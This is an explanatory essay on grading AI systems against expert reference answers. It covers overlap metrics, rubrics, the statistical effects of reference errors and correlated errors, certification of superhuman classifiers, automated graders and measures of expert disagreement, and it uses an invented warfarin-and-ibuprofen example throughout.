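# Expert Human Answers as the Standard for Judging AI

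## What it means to grade AI against an expert's answer

Researchers evaluate AI systems by giving them tasks and scoring the results. Scoring is mechanical for arithmetic or a multiple-choice exam, but much of what people want from AI, such as advice, a legal memo, or a summary of research, has many acceptable answers. One common solution is to have a human expert answer the question in advance and grade the AI's answer against the expert's. The expert's answer is called a *reference answer*. If the evaluation treats it as correct by definition, it is also a *gold standard*. The person or program that assigns the score is the *grader*, and a language model in that role is an *automated grader*.

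In an invented case, a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. A doctor writes two sentences: "Do not take ibuprofen while you are on warfarin, because the two together can cause serious bleeding. Acetaminophen is safe to use instead." An AI system writes two paragraphs. It advises against ibuprofen, adds that naproxen carries the same danger, and says the combination roughly doubles the risk of bleeding in the stomach and gut. It recommends acetaminophen (paracetamol) but cautions that full doses over several days can strengthen warfarin's effect. It also lists warning signs such as black stools and asks the patient to call the clinic if they have already taken ibuprofen.

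The doctor and the AI agree on the main point, and the evidence supports them. *Shared Decision-Making for Drug-Drug Interactions* reports nearly twice the risk of gastrointestinal bleeding for warfarin combined with a painkiller in the same class as ibuprofen, compared with warfarin alone. *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants* cites a similar increase among 51,794 Danish patients on anticoagulants, and about the same increase for bleeding inside the skull. Although the medicine is fairly settled here, the AI's score still depends on what the evaluator does with the doctor's two sentences.

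### Four jobs for one expert answer

The evaluator might use the doctor's answer as a template, with a program that gives the AI a higher score the more words the two answers share. If the AI wrote 150 words, including 18 of the doctor's 23, it covered 78 percent of the doctor's words, but only 12 percent of its own words match. Its score depends on which percentage the program reports, and neither has much to do with whether the advice is medically sound. An answer that copied the doctor's but left out the word "not" would still match on every remaining word, even though following it could put the patient in hospital.

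The same two sentences can instead be a source of facts for the grader, which then checks whether the AI's claims agree with the doctor's, regardless of wording. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an automated grader receives the question, the reference answer and the AI's answer, and decides whether the AI is correct with respect to the reference. Under the strict prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the grader may accept an answer only if it is equivalent in meaning to the reference, and may not use outside knowledge, so it depends on the reference being right. With that prompt, the AI passes on ibuprofen but may fail for its caution about acetaminophen, which the doctor called safe without qualification. The grader could confirm that the caution is sound if it were allowed to consult a pharmacology textbook.

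In a *blinded comparison*, a grader, often another doctor, chooses between the AI's answer and the doctor's without knowing who or what wrote them. The AI's *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the grader chooses its answer. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares AI work with the work of professionals in this way. The caution about acetaminophen can now help the AI, since the grader doesn't have to agree with the doctor. Length could help or hurt, because some graders will find two paragraphs thorough and others will think of a patient who wanted a yes or a no. The evaluator learns which answer the grader preferred, but not whether either was good enough to send.

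Finally, the doctor's answer can be used to write a *rubric*, a list of separately scored criteria that an answer should meet or avoid. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, each criterion carries positive or negative points, and the grader marks it as met or not (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that HealthBench involved 262 physicians and has 48,562 criteria over 5,000 conversations. HealthBench's physicians wrote criteria directly. Other evaluators extract them from an expert's answer, as *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) did with physicians' replies to 201 real patient questions. A second group of physicians split the replies into 1,589 statements, 892 that an answer must have and 697 that are nice to have. The AI's "comprehensiveness" is the share of must-have statements that its answer contains. Its "hallucination rate"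 counts the statements, must-have or nice-to-have, that its answer contradicts.

In the warfarin case, the doctor's reply yields three statements: avoid ibuprofen, the combination can cause serious bleeding, and acetaminophen is safe. If the physicians mark the first two as must-have, the AI scores 100 percent on comprehensiveness, though its caution about acetaminophen may count as a "hallucination." The AI's warnings about naproxen and black stools add nothing to its score because the doctor mentioned neither.

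The grade also depends a good deal on how the rubric's author interprets the expert's answer. *Rubricon* (2026) has a language model write the rubric and tells it that the expert's response is one good answer, and that other good answers should still pass. *RubricHub* (2026) instead tells the model to add criteria enforcing any safety notes or formatting that the reference contains but the question didn't request. With the doctor's reply as the reference, that prompt could produce a criterion for brevity, and the AI's two paragraphs would lose points. Deciding what is essential also takes judgment. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), GPT-4o picked the must-have statements out of experts' explanations, and a medical student who checked 293 statements agreed with it 80.9 percent of the time. Corrected for chance, that is a kappa of 0.554, where 1 would be perfect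 agreement.

### Why evaluators turn to experts

The obvious reason to grade AI against an expert's answer is that many problems have no answer key. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025) covers life cycle assessment, the accounting of a product's environmental effects, and notes that many problems in the field have no gold answer, only an argument that is clear and appropriate in a given context. Such problems are common in professional work. In *DOLOMITES*, Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues collected 519 writing tasks from 266 experts in 25 fields, including drafting a petition against a decision and listing radiotherapy options for a cancer patient. Other experts judged that about 61 percent of the tasks would take between an hour and a week. Nobody can look up the solutions to these tasks, so someone who does the work for a living has to supply them, or at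 least correct them. In *DOLOMITES*, a language model drafted the examples and the experts then edited them heavily.

Lay graders would be cheaper, but they miss errors. Manes and colleagues warn that AI answers may be medically dangerous in subtle ways that everyday users do not notice. The warfarin patient, for example, can say whether an answer was clear and kind, but probably cannot say whether the caution about acetaminophen is correct, because they wrote in to find out.

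Expert answers also carry authority. "As good as a doctor" carries more weight with a hospital or a regulator than "as good as our annotators", and published evaluations draw on that authority by reporting credentials. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the experts who drafted the reference answers had at least five years of professional experience. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) relied on three intensive care specialists, each with more than ten years of experience and a senior title. Credentials are easy to report and are some evidence of quality, but they are indirect evidence about any particular answer, especially one written in a hurry.

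Grading against expert answers is also cheaper once those answers exist. Manes and colleagues spent roughly 400 hours and $26,000 on their 201 answers, or about two hours and $130 each. Any number of AI systems can then be graded on the same 201 questions without more work from doctors. Blinded comparisons with expert graders don't offer this saving, because the experts must read every new system's answers.

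### Where the term and the method came from

AI evaluation took the term "gold standard" from medicine, which had taken it from finance, where it meant a currency with a value fixed in gold. Jones and Podolsky (2015), in *The History and Fate of the Gold Standard*, trace the term's move into medicine through two leading medical journals. In 1975 a review in *The Lancet* applied it to new diagnostic criteria for liver disease. By the early 1980s, when the United States had already abandoned the monetary gold standard, researchers were using the term for particular procedures such as cardiac catheterization.

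In diagnostic testing, researchers measure how often a new test errs by comparing its results with those of the gold standard test. According to *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, the gold standard test has no false positives and no false negatives "by definition", so every disagreement counts as the new test's mistake.

Medical writers have long objected to taking the definition literally. Brodsky and Lichtenstein (2020), in *The Gold Standard and the Pyrite Principle*, endorse the view of Claassen (2005), in *The gold standard*, that the phrase should mean "the best tool available at the present time" and not imply perfection. Cardoso, Pereira and colleagues (2014), in *What is gold standard and what is ground truth?*, reserve "gold standard" for a method that researchers have checked by other means, such as under a microscope. They use "ground truth" for consensus values that researchers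 use as a reference but have not checked and cannot check. By these definitions, most expert answers to open-ended questions are not gold standards. AI evaluators use the term anyway, sometimes knowingly. *Online Symptom Checkers* concedes that clinical practice has no ideal way to triage patients and no perfect list of possible diagnoses, but explains that evaluators still need gold standard labels to compute a score.

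The scoring itself has a different ancestry, in machine translation. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed judging a machine's translation by its closeness to professional human ones. Human judges could take months and their labor was good for one use only, while developers wanted to check the effect of daily changes. BLEU counts the runs of one, two, three and four words that a translation shares with the references. For each length n, the precision pₙ is the share of the machine's runs that match, with a cap so that repeating a common word earns nothing extra. The score is

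BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP is a penalty for brevity. It equals 1 if the translation is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), for a translation of c words and a reference of r.

The doctor's answer with "not" deleted scores about 0.92 out of 1 by this formula. A human translator in the original tests scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two. The comparison is a little unfair because BLEU's inventors never meant it to score single sentences. They knew that a fluent translation containing "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference uses "economy of East Asia". They therefore averaged over a whole test set, with references from several translators, so that chance differences in wording would affect all systems alike and cancel out.

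*ROUGE* (2004) brought the same idea to summarization, counting the overlap between a computer's summary and "ideal" summaries written by humans. According to Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki's *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), comparing generated text with human references became the most common way to evaluate it automatically.

Word matching can fail outside the setting it was designed for, as it did with medical advice. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with doctors' ratings of AI answers to patients' questions. On English questions about skin conditions and wounds, the ROUGE variant that counts single words was almost unrelated to the doctors' overall ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.04. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which graded with access to the reference answers, reached 0.40 and 0.36.

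They also held back one doctor's answer to each wound question and scored it against the other doctors' answers. It scored lower than GPT-4o's answers on every automatic measure, in English and in Chinese, although human experts favored the doctors by 0.975 to 0.86 in English and 0.975 to 0.66 in Chinese. The test favors GPT-4o because its answers were compared with three references and the doctors' with only two, and extra references raise overlap scores. That might explain the narrow English gaps, but it seems unlikely to explain the gap in Chinese ROUGE scores, which were 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for the doctors. Expert references still helped GPT-4o grade answers to the wound questions. Its grades correlated better with the doctors' ratings when it had three references (0.38 on average) than when it had none (0.24).

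### What the method takes for granted

An evaluator who treats the doctor's two sentences as correct by definition assumes that a single expert represents the profession, that the sample shows experts at their best, and that no submitted answer will be better than the expert's.

Another doctor might have told the warfarin patient to call before taking anything. *Online Symptom Checkers* reports that clinicians' labels vary considerably even within one specialty, and predicts that they will shift with the seniority and type of clinician. *Response drift across frontier large language models* acknowledges that one expert reference cannot cover all the acceptable answers, but still uses one per question. Experts agree more on narrow questions. In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, three specialists working separately from full case files reached a kappa of 0.82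 for agreement on each patient's main diagnosis.

Some answers that count as expert are written under much better conditions than others. The physicians behind K-QA had unlimited time, medical databases and a colleague to review their answers. In Yim and colleagues' collection of skin questions, a doctor replied only "Consider Plantar wart" (translated from Chinese) to a patient whose lesions had spread after two months of a spray and then a corn ointment.

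The assumption that no answer will be better than the expert's was reasonable in 2002. In the BLEU tests, the weaker of the two human translators, a native speaker of neither language, scored 0.19 against two references, and the best machine scored 0.09. The assumption is harder to accept when the AI's answer includes a caution about acetaminophen that the doctor left out. In a blinded comparison, the AI can win because of that caution. If the doctor's answer is the template or the only source of facts, matching it is the best possible result, and the caution can only lower the AI's score. With a rubric, the effect depends on whether the people who wrote it looked beyond the doctor's answer.

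## What errors in the expert answers do to a measured score

A score based on an expert's answers measures how often the AI system matches the expert, but most readers want to know how often the system is right. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) distinguishes agreement with the truth from agreement with the human reference, and warns that an increase in agreement with the reference may not be an increase in agreement with the truth. The difference between the two is easiest to calculate for yes/no questions, each with a true answer that the evaluator cannot see.

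### When the errors are independent

Let e be the share of questions the expert gets right and a the share the system gets right. Assume that their errors are independent, so the system is no more likely to be wrong where the expert is wrong than anywhere else. Their answers match when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer:

measured agreement = ae + (1 − a)(1 − e)

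If the expert is right 80% of the time, a perfect system scores 80%. A system that is right 95% of the time scores 77%, because it and the expert are both right on 76% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 1%. A second, equally accurate expert scores 68%. To score 100%, a system has to match all of the first expert's answers, including the mistakes, so it is right only 80% of the time.

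The same formula can be written as (1 − e) + (2e − 1)a, so differences in true accuracy between systems are multiplied by 2e − 1. When e is 0.80, that factor is 0.6, and a ten-point lead in true accuracy becomes a six-point lead in measured score. The ranking stays the same as long as e is above one half. At exactly one half, every system scores 50%, and below that, the better system gets the lower score.

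Smaller differences take more questions to detect. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated how many imperfectly labeled questions are worth one perfectly labeled question, and found that the number can be surprisingly low. By the formula above, the number is about 1.4 when an expert who is right 95% of the time grades a system that is right 80% of the time. If the two accuracies are swapped, it is about ten. The system scores 77% in both cases, because a and e are interchangeable in the formula, so an evaluator cannot tell from the score alone whether the expert or the system made most of the mistakes.

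An evaluator who knows e can correct the score by solving the formula for a. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes a similar correction for automated graders by including their rates of true and false positives in the estimate. An evaluator who doesn't know e can estimate it from how often experts agree. Two equally good experts with independent errors agree on e² + (1 − e)² of the questions, so 68% agreement implies that each is right 80% of the time. In medicine, *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* uses kappa to make this kind of correction when both the new test and the reference test depend on experts' unreliable readings.

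So far we have assumed that the expert is equally reliable on every question. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) calculated what happens when raters correctly label 80% of the items that are truly positive but only 70% of those that are truly negative. A classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) with 99% accuracy agrees with one such rater 74% of the time, and with the majority of five such raters 88% of the time.

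Errors in the reference distort a measured score more when the condition is rare. In an example from *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, one case in ten is truly positive, the reference is right 90% of the time and the classifier 80%. Overall agreement is 74%, as the formula predicts. But the classifier appears to catch only half the positives, because half the cases the reference calls positive are really negative.

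If the expert is more reliable on some answers than on others, the errors can change how systems rank. Suppose half the true answers are yes, and the expert gets 95% of those right but only 65% of the noes, for an average of 80%. A system that is right on 90% of the yeses and 80% of the noes is 85% accurate and scores 72.5% against the expert's answers. Another that is right on 80% of the yeses and 96% of the noes is 88% accurate but scores only 70.4%.

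### Questions with many wrong answers

When there are several ways to be wrong, two wrong answers need not match. If c is the chance that they coincide, the formula becomes

measured agreement = ae + (1 − a)(1 − e)c

For a yes/no question, c is 1. With four options and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, c is one third, and the 95% system scores 76.3% instead of 77%. If wrong answers almost never match, the score is close to ae. Differences between systems' scores are then only multiplied by e, and the ranking holds even if the expert is usually wrong, as long as the errors are independent.

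Errors do not spread evenly across the wrong options, though, because some are more tempting than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two AI systems probably have more in common than an AI system and a doctor, so c may well be lower when an AI is compared with a doctor. But a widespread misconception can mislead both.

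### When the system repeats the expert's mistakes

These formulas depend heavily on the assumption that a system's errors are independent of the expert's, and an evaluation can go badly wrong when they aren't. For example, an expert might get 80 of 100 yes/no questions right. System A is 95% accurate, and its errors are independent of the expert's. System B gets 75 of those 80 questions right but repeats 10 of the expert's 20 errors, so it is 85% accurate.

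| System | Right, matches expert | Right, contradicts expert | Wrong, matches expert | Wrong, contradicts expert | True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| System A | 76 | 19 | 1 | 4 | 95% | 77% |
| System B | 75 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 85% | 85% |
| Copy of the expert | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 100% |

System B scores eight points higher than System A although it makes three times as many mistakes. On the 20 questions that the expert got wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong and a repeated mistake is marked right. The score therefore equals true accuracy, minus the expert's errors that the system avoids, plus the ones that it repeats. For System A that is 95 − 19 + 1 = 77, and for System B it is 85 − 10 + 10 = 85. System B would still be ahead, with 79%, if it had the same overall accuracy but repeated only 7 of the expert's errors.

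An evaluator who knows that the expert is right 80% of the time, but not how often the AI makes the same errors, can conclude very little from these scores. A score of 77% could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 57% to 97%, and a score of 85% anywhere from 65% to 95%. Lam and Stork also derived upper and lower bounds for the case where labeler and classifier are not independent. Resnick and colleagues likewise show that when labels are 90% right, a perfect classifier and one that is right 80% of the time can both score 90%. They consider it generally unsafe to assume that a classifier's errors are unrelated to those of human labelers.

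One reason to expect shared errors is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose an expert and a system are both right on 60 easy questions and each is right on half of 40 hard ones, with no tendency to miss the same hard ones. Both are 80% accurate, and they agree on 80 questions, whereas the formula gives 68. Similar training is another reason. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, expected clinicians with similar training to misclassify the same patients in similar ways. An AI system that learned from the textbooks and guidelines the expert studied could make the same mistakes as the expert, and the risk is more direct if a language model drafted the reference answer, as in DOLOMITES.

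The expert and the system may also have the same incomplete information. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* discusses AI that looks for inflammation around the root of a tooth, with a dentist's reading of the same X-ray as the reference. If the disease does not show on that X-ray, both can miss it, and the AI is scored as correct. The dentist's reading can support a claim about what is visible in the image, but not a claim about whether the patient has the disease. Much the same problem arises when an expert and an AI system read the same one-paragraph case summary.

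*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a new test detects 80% of true cases and the reference test detects only half. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test's measured detection rate is the correct 80%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4 among people with the disease, the measured rate rises to 96%. The correlation between System B's errors and the expert's is 0.49. In simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference often caused only limited bias in the difference between two tests' sensitivity and specificity. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other test's were not, which is the case when System B is compared with System A.

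### Certifying a system that beats its annotators

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows that, under two assumptions, human labels that contain errors can still be used to prove that a system is more accurate than the average annotator. The method calculates an upper bound on the annotators' average accuracy and a lower bound on the system's accuracy. If the system's lower bound is above the annotators' upper bound, the system is better than the average annotator.

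The ceiling comes from how often annotators agree. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so their rate of agreement is at least as high as the rate at which both are right. The first assumption is that one annotator's being right does not make another less likely to be right. It follows that both are right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs gives

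average annotator accuracy ≤ √(average pairwise agreement)

Two experts who are each right 80% of the time and agree on 68% of questions have a ceiling of 82.5%, so the bound can be fairly tight. The strict version includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves in the average, which raises the ceiling when there are few annotators. Xu and colleagues also use an approximate version that leaves out this self-agreement.

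The floor is the system's agreement with the annotators' combined label, usually a majority vote. The second assumption here is that where the combined label is wrong, the system gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. For yes/no questions, this means the system avoids more of the reference's errors than it repeats. In the table above, System A avoids 19 errors and repeats 1, so its score of 77% is a valid floor, though far below its accuracy of 95%. System B avoids 10 and repeats 10, which puts it exactly on the boundary. The copy of the expert repeats every error, so its "floor" of 100% is above its true accuracy of 80%.

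Xu and colleagues applied the method to SNLI, a test in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. With five annotators and 10,000 test items, average human accuracy had a strict ceiling of 90.4% and an approximate ceiling of 87.9%. A model called SemBERT matched the combined labels 91.9% of the time, above both ceilings. Using the approximate ceiling, Xu and colleagues calculated a confidence of at least 0.9997 that SemBERT beat the average annotator. On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, StructBERT scored 97.1%, above the strict ceiling of 96.0% and the approximate ceiling of 93.9%. The confidence that it beat the average annotator was only 0.47 to 0.62, mostly because the test had just 1,821 sentences. On the five-category version of the same task, the best model scored 59.1%, well below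 the approximate ceiling of 66.0%.

These confidence figures allow for chance in the choice of test items, but not for the possibility that an assumption is false. Xu and colleagues checked the assumptions on two tasks with known answers, in which ten online workers picked out the most common color or shape in 100 images, and both assumptions held. The second was easy to satisfy, however, because the models had learned from separate, computer-generated images and could not have picked up the workers' mistakes. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers, where possible, to check the assumptions on a real task.

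When annotators share errors, their agreement rises but their accuracy does not. This only loosens the ceiling on their accuracy, which makes it harder to certify a system that really is better than they are. The floor on the system's accuracy is more fragile, because a majority vote cannot remove a mistake that most of the annotators make, and a system that makes the same mistake gets credit for it.

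The method can then rate a system as superhuman when it is slightly less accurate than the average annotator. In an invented example, five annotators share a misconception that leads them to the wrong answer on 20 questions in 100. Each also carelessly departs from the shared view on one question in ten, at random. Their average accuracy is 74%, any two of them agree 82% of the time, and the approximate ceiling is 90.6%. A system with the same misconception gets those 20 questions and 7 others wrong, so its accuracy is 73%. The majority vote almost always follows the shared view, so the system matches the vote on about 92% of questions, which is above the ceiling.

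Cormack and Kołcz, in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, report that people labeling emails had higher error rates than the best spam filters, including filters trained on labels from the same source. A filter can become more accurate than the people who taught it because random errors in training data tend to cancel out, though mistakes that everyone makes do not.

### Two imperfect tests and no gold standard

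Medical statisticians studied this problem long before it came up with language models. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) estimate the error rates of a new test and a standard test together, without treating either as the truth. They mention computer diagnosis, which looks worse than it is if the evaluator takes a physician's diagnosis as correct.

It requires results from both tests in two populations where the disease is not equally common. Each test has a false positive rate and a false negative rate, which must be the same in both populations, and each population has its own disease rate, so there are six unknowns. Each population also yields four counts (both tests positive, both negative, and the two kinds of disagreement). Since the total is known, three of the four are free to vary, which gives six independent numbers for six unknowns. As *Comparison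 of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* writes it, the chance that both tests are positive is

Se₁Se₂p + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − p)

where p is the share of the population with the disease, Se is a test's sensitivity (the share of sick individuals it detects) and Sp its specificity (the share of healthy ones it clears). The other three outcomes have similar formulas.

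Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the new Tine test and the standard Mantoux test, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. An evaluator who treated Mantoux as the gold standard would find that Tine missed 22% of cases in the school district (4 of 18) and 3.4% in the sanatorium (31 of 918). The rates differ because tuberculosis was so rare in the school district that a good part of the Mantoux positives there were false alarms. Hui and Walter's method gives miss rates across both groups of 3.1% for Tine and 3.4% for Mantoux. An earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis proven by bacterial culture found miss rates of 3.3% and 3.0% for the two tests.

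In principle, an evaluator could replace the Mantoux test with an expert and the Tine test with an AI system, use two sets of questions with different proportions of yes answers, and estimate the accuracy of both. But the method assumes that the two tests' errors are independent given the patient's true state. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases, e.g. X-ray versus blood test." Their own example, two skin tests, does not fit that description very well, though the culture results suggest that this did little harm to the estimated miss rates. An expert and an AI system trained on experts' writing fit it no better than the two skin tests do.

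The two-test design cannot reveal the problem either, because estimating the six unknowns uses up all six numbers. Walter and Irwig note that three observers are enough to estimate everything from a single population. With four or more, some information is left over to test for independence, although the test may have little power. They also describe how errors shared by two observers can make the third look worse. Three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers, and the model estimated that the second missed 36% of abnormal cases while the others missed 24% and 25%. The second radiologist may have been less accurate or used different criteria, but the other two making the same mistakes could also produce this pattern. System A can look worse for the same reason when the expert and System B share errors.

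Later methods have not removed the difficulty. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several corrections on simulated data in which the two tests had correlated errors. All performed poorly, as expected, since they were designed for independent errors. More complicated models allow for some dependence, but *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that the analyst must know which tests are dependent to use them.

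### Graders that agree with experts as often as experts agree

A popular argument for automated graders relies on a similar assumption. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other. Based on this finding, it suggests that language models can be a reasonably reliable substitute for human evaluation.

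The argument works when the experts are equally good and errors are independent. If two experts agree on 68% of yes/no verdicts, and a grader agrees with each of them on 68%, all three are right 80% of the time. The argument fails for the panel with the shared misconception, whose members agree with one another 82% of the time but are right only 74% of the time. A grader that departs from their shared view on 10 questions in 100 will also agree with each of them 82% of the time. That grader is right on 70% of questions if the departures are all new mistakes, and on 90% if they all correct the misconception. The agreement figures are the same in both cases, so an evaluator cannot tell from them whether the grader is worse than the experts or much better.

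Comparisons of agreement rates are often unfair. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed three studies in which language models rated code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and code readability. In the readability study, Mistral Large's agreement with the median of nine students' ratings was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the students' agreement with one another was only 0.23. But a median is easier to match than a single student's rating because it smooths out individual quirks. When He and colleagues compared each student with the median of the other eight, the students' agreement rose to 0.40, higher than the model's, although with 124 pieces of code the difference was not statistically significant.

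He and colleagues also looked at code summaries whose quality the human raters disagreed about. On these, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat the raters by 0.43. They then put a human rater in the model's place and counted a summary as disputed when the other two raters disagreed. That human seemed to beat the other two by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python. If an evaluator selects the items on which people disagree, those people will look unreliable next to almost any rater whose scores weren't used in the selection.

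Using several automated graders helps less when they tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI graders choose the better of two responses, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. By a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of graders and ρ the correlation, the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent graders. Three frontier models from different companies were each much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

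Errors in the answer key might explain some of that correlation. If graders each disagree with the truth on 5% of items, independently, and the key is wrong on 3%, they will usually all be marked wrong where the key is wrong. Their measured accuracy will be about 92%, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.33 even though their real errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation among their ten weaker graders, but those graders made so many mistakes of their own that a few bad labels had little effect. For very accurate graders, a few bad labels could account for a large part of the apparent error.

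### Answers that are not simply right or wrong

An evaluator can break the doctor's reply to the warfarin patient into claims that can each be judged yes or no, then apply the arithmetic to each one. For example, an AI answer that calls acetaminophen safe without qualification repeats the doctor's omission and gets credit for it.

Open-ended answers also add a source of error that yes/no questions lack, because two good answers can fail to match. If r is the chance that the grader counts two acceptable answers as equivalent, the formula becomes

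measured agreement = aer + (1 − a)(1 − e)c

Wrong answers to open-ended questions probably coincide less often than wrong answers to a four-option question, so the second term is usually small. But r can differ between systems. If the expert is right 80% of the time, a system that is right 95% of the time but organizes its answers differently, with an r of 0.80, scores about 61%. A system that is right 85% of the time and writes much as the expert does, with an r of 0.95, scores about 65%. The less accurate system scores higher, even though neither system shares any of the expert's errors.

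Rubrics make r less important, since the grader checks for particular content rather than overall resemblance, but shared errors can reappear in the grading. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of automated grader and found that they agreed with each other more than with the human labels and made many of the same errors. It lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading, conventions that the rubric never states, and disagreement among the human raters, but its data cannot separate them. Scales with more than two levels also make errors harder to estimate. Walter and Irwig count two error rates for a yes/no rater and twelve for a rater on a four-point scale.

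Some parts of an open-ended answer may have no correct version. Whether warfarin and ibuprofen together cause bleeding is a question of fact, but how long the reply should be is largely a matter of judgment. Resnick and colleagues argue that when raters disagree because of legitimate differences in judgment, evaluators should score the system against one rater at a time and average the results, rather than combine the raters into a majority vote. The average estimates how well the system would satisfy a rater chosen at random. They conclude that no way of scoring against human labels has a sound theoretical justification when the question is factual, every mistake is equally harmful, and nobody can check the answer. They think such cases are uncommon, because most evaluators would consider an obvious mistake worse than a borderline one.

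## How often experts disagree, and what the disagreement consists of

When two doctors grade the same AI answer differently, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may have legitimate reasons to disagree. What the evaluator should do depends on the cause.

A *slip* is a mistake that experts would correct if they looked again. A doctor grading the AI's reply to the warfarin patient might skim past the sentence about acetaminophen and mark the advice as missing.

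*Missing information* leads experts to make different assumptions about the same question. Suppose a parent writes that a child has a fever of 39°C and asks whether to go to the hospital. A doctor who pictures a six-week-old baby rightly says to go now, while a doctor who pictures a cheerful six-year-old rightly says to wait and see.

Experts can disagree because of *unsettled evidence*, when a question is complete but research has not answered it. For example, doctors disagree about whether a healthy 80-year-old with high cholesterol should start a statin, because trials have included relatively few people that age.

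Experts can also agree on all the facts and differ in *values or style*. Two doctors might both put the chance that a headache signals something serious at one in a thousand. One orders a scan, and the other thinks a scan isn't worth the worry and expense. Likewise, some doctors would prefer the two-sentence reply for the warfarin patient, and others the two-paragraph one.

More careful grading reduces slips, and better questions supply missing information. Neither will do much about the statin or the scan.

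### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two graders give the same label. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. If two doctors each approve 90% of answers at random, without reading them, they will still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

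Graders who agree only as often as they would by chance therefore score 0. If our two doctors agree on 90% of the answers, their kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If good and bad answers were equally common, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged whether AI answers to exam-style questions were correct. On average, two physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.612. They could see the original flashcard's answer while grading, which probably increased their agreement. They agreed much less about how difficult the questions were, with a score of 0.208 on a scale similar to kappa.

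Kappa can also make close agreement look poor. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of engineering problems built from templates, each of which generates many versions of a problem. Three experts reviewed 30 electrical engineering templates and were unanimous on 27. But only 5 of their 90 decisions were rejections, so two experts would agree about 90% of the time by chance. They agreed about 93% of the time, so kappa was only 0.365. Kappas from different tasks are therefore hard to compare without knowing how common each label was.

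Variance shares show where the differences between labels come from. Suppose we record each "met" as 1 and each "not met" as 0. These numbers vary partly because lenient doctors give more 1s than strict ones, and partly because some criteria are easier to meet, whoever is grading. A statistical model estimates how much each factor contributes, and the remaining variation is called the residual.

### Physicians grading AI answers in HealthBench

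*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is the most detailed analysis of this kind. It covers 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each on whether an AI reply in a health conversation met a particular criterion. The judgments span 34 criteria and 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which gives a kappa of a little under 0.4 by the formula above.

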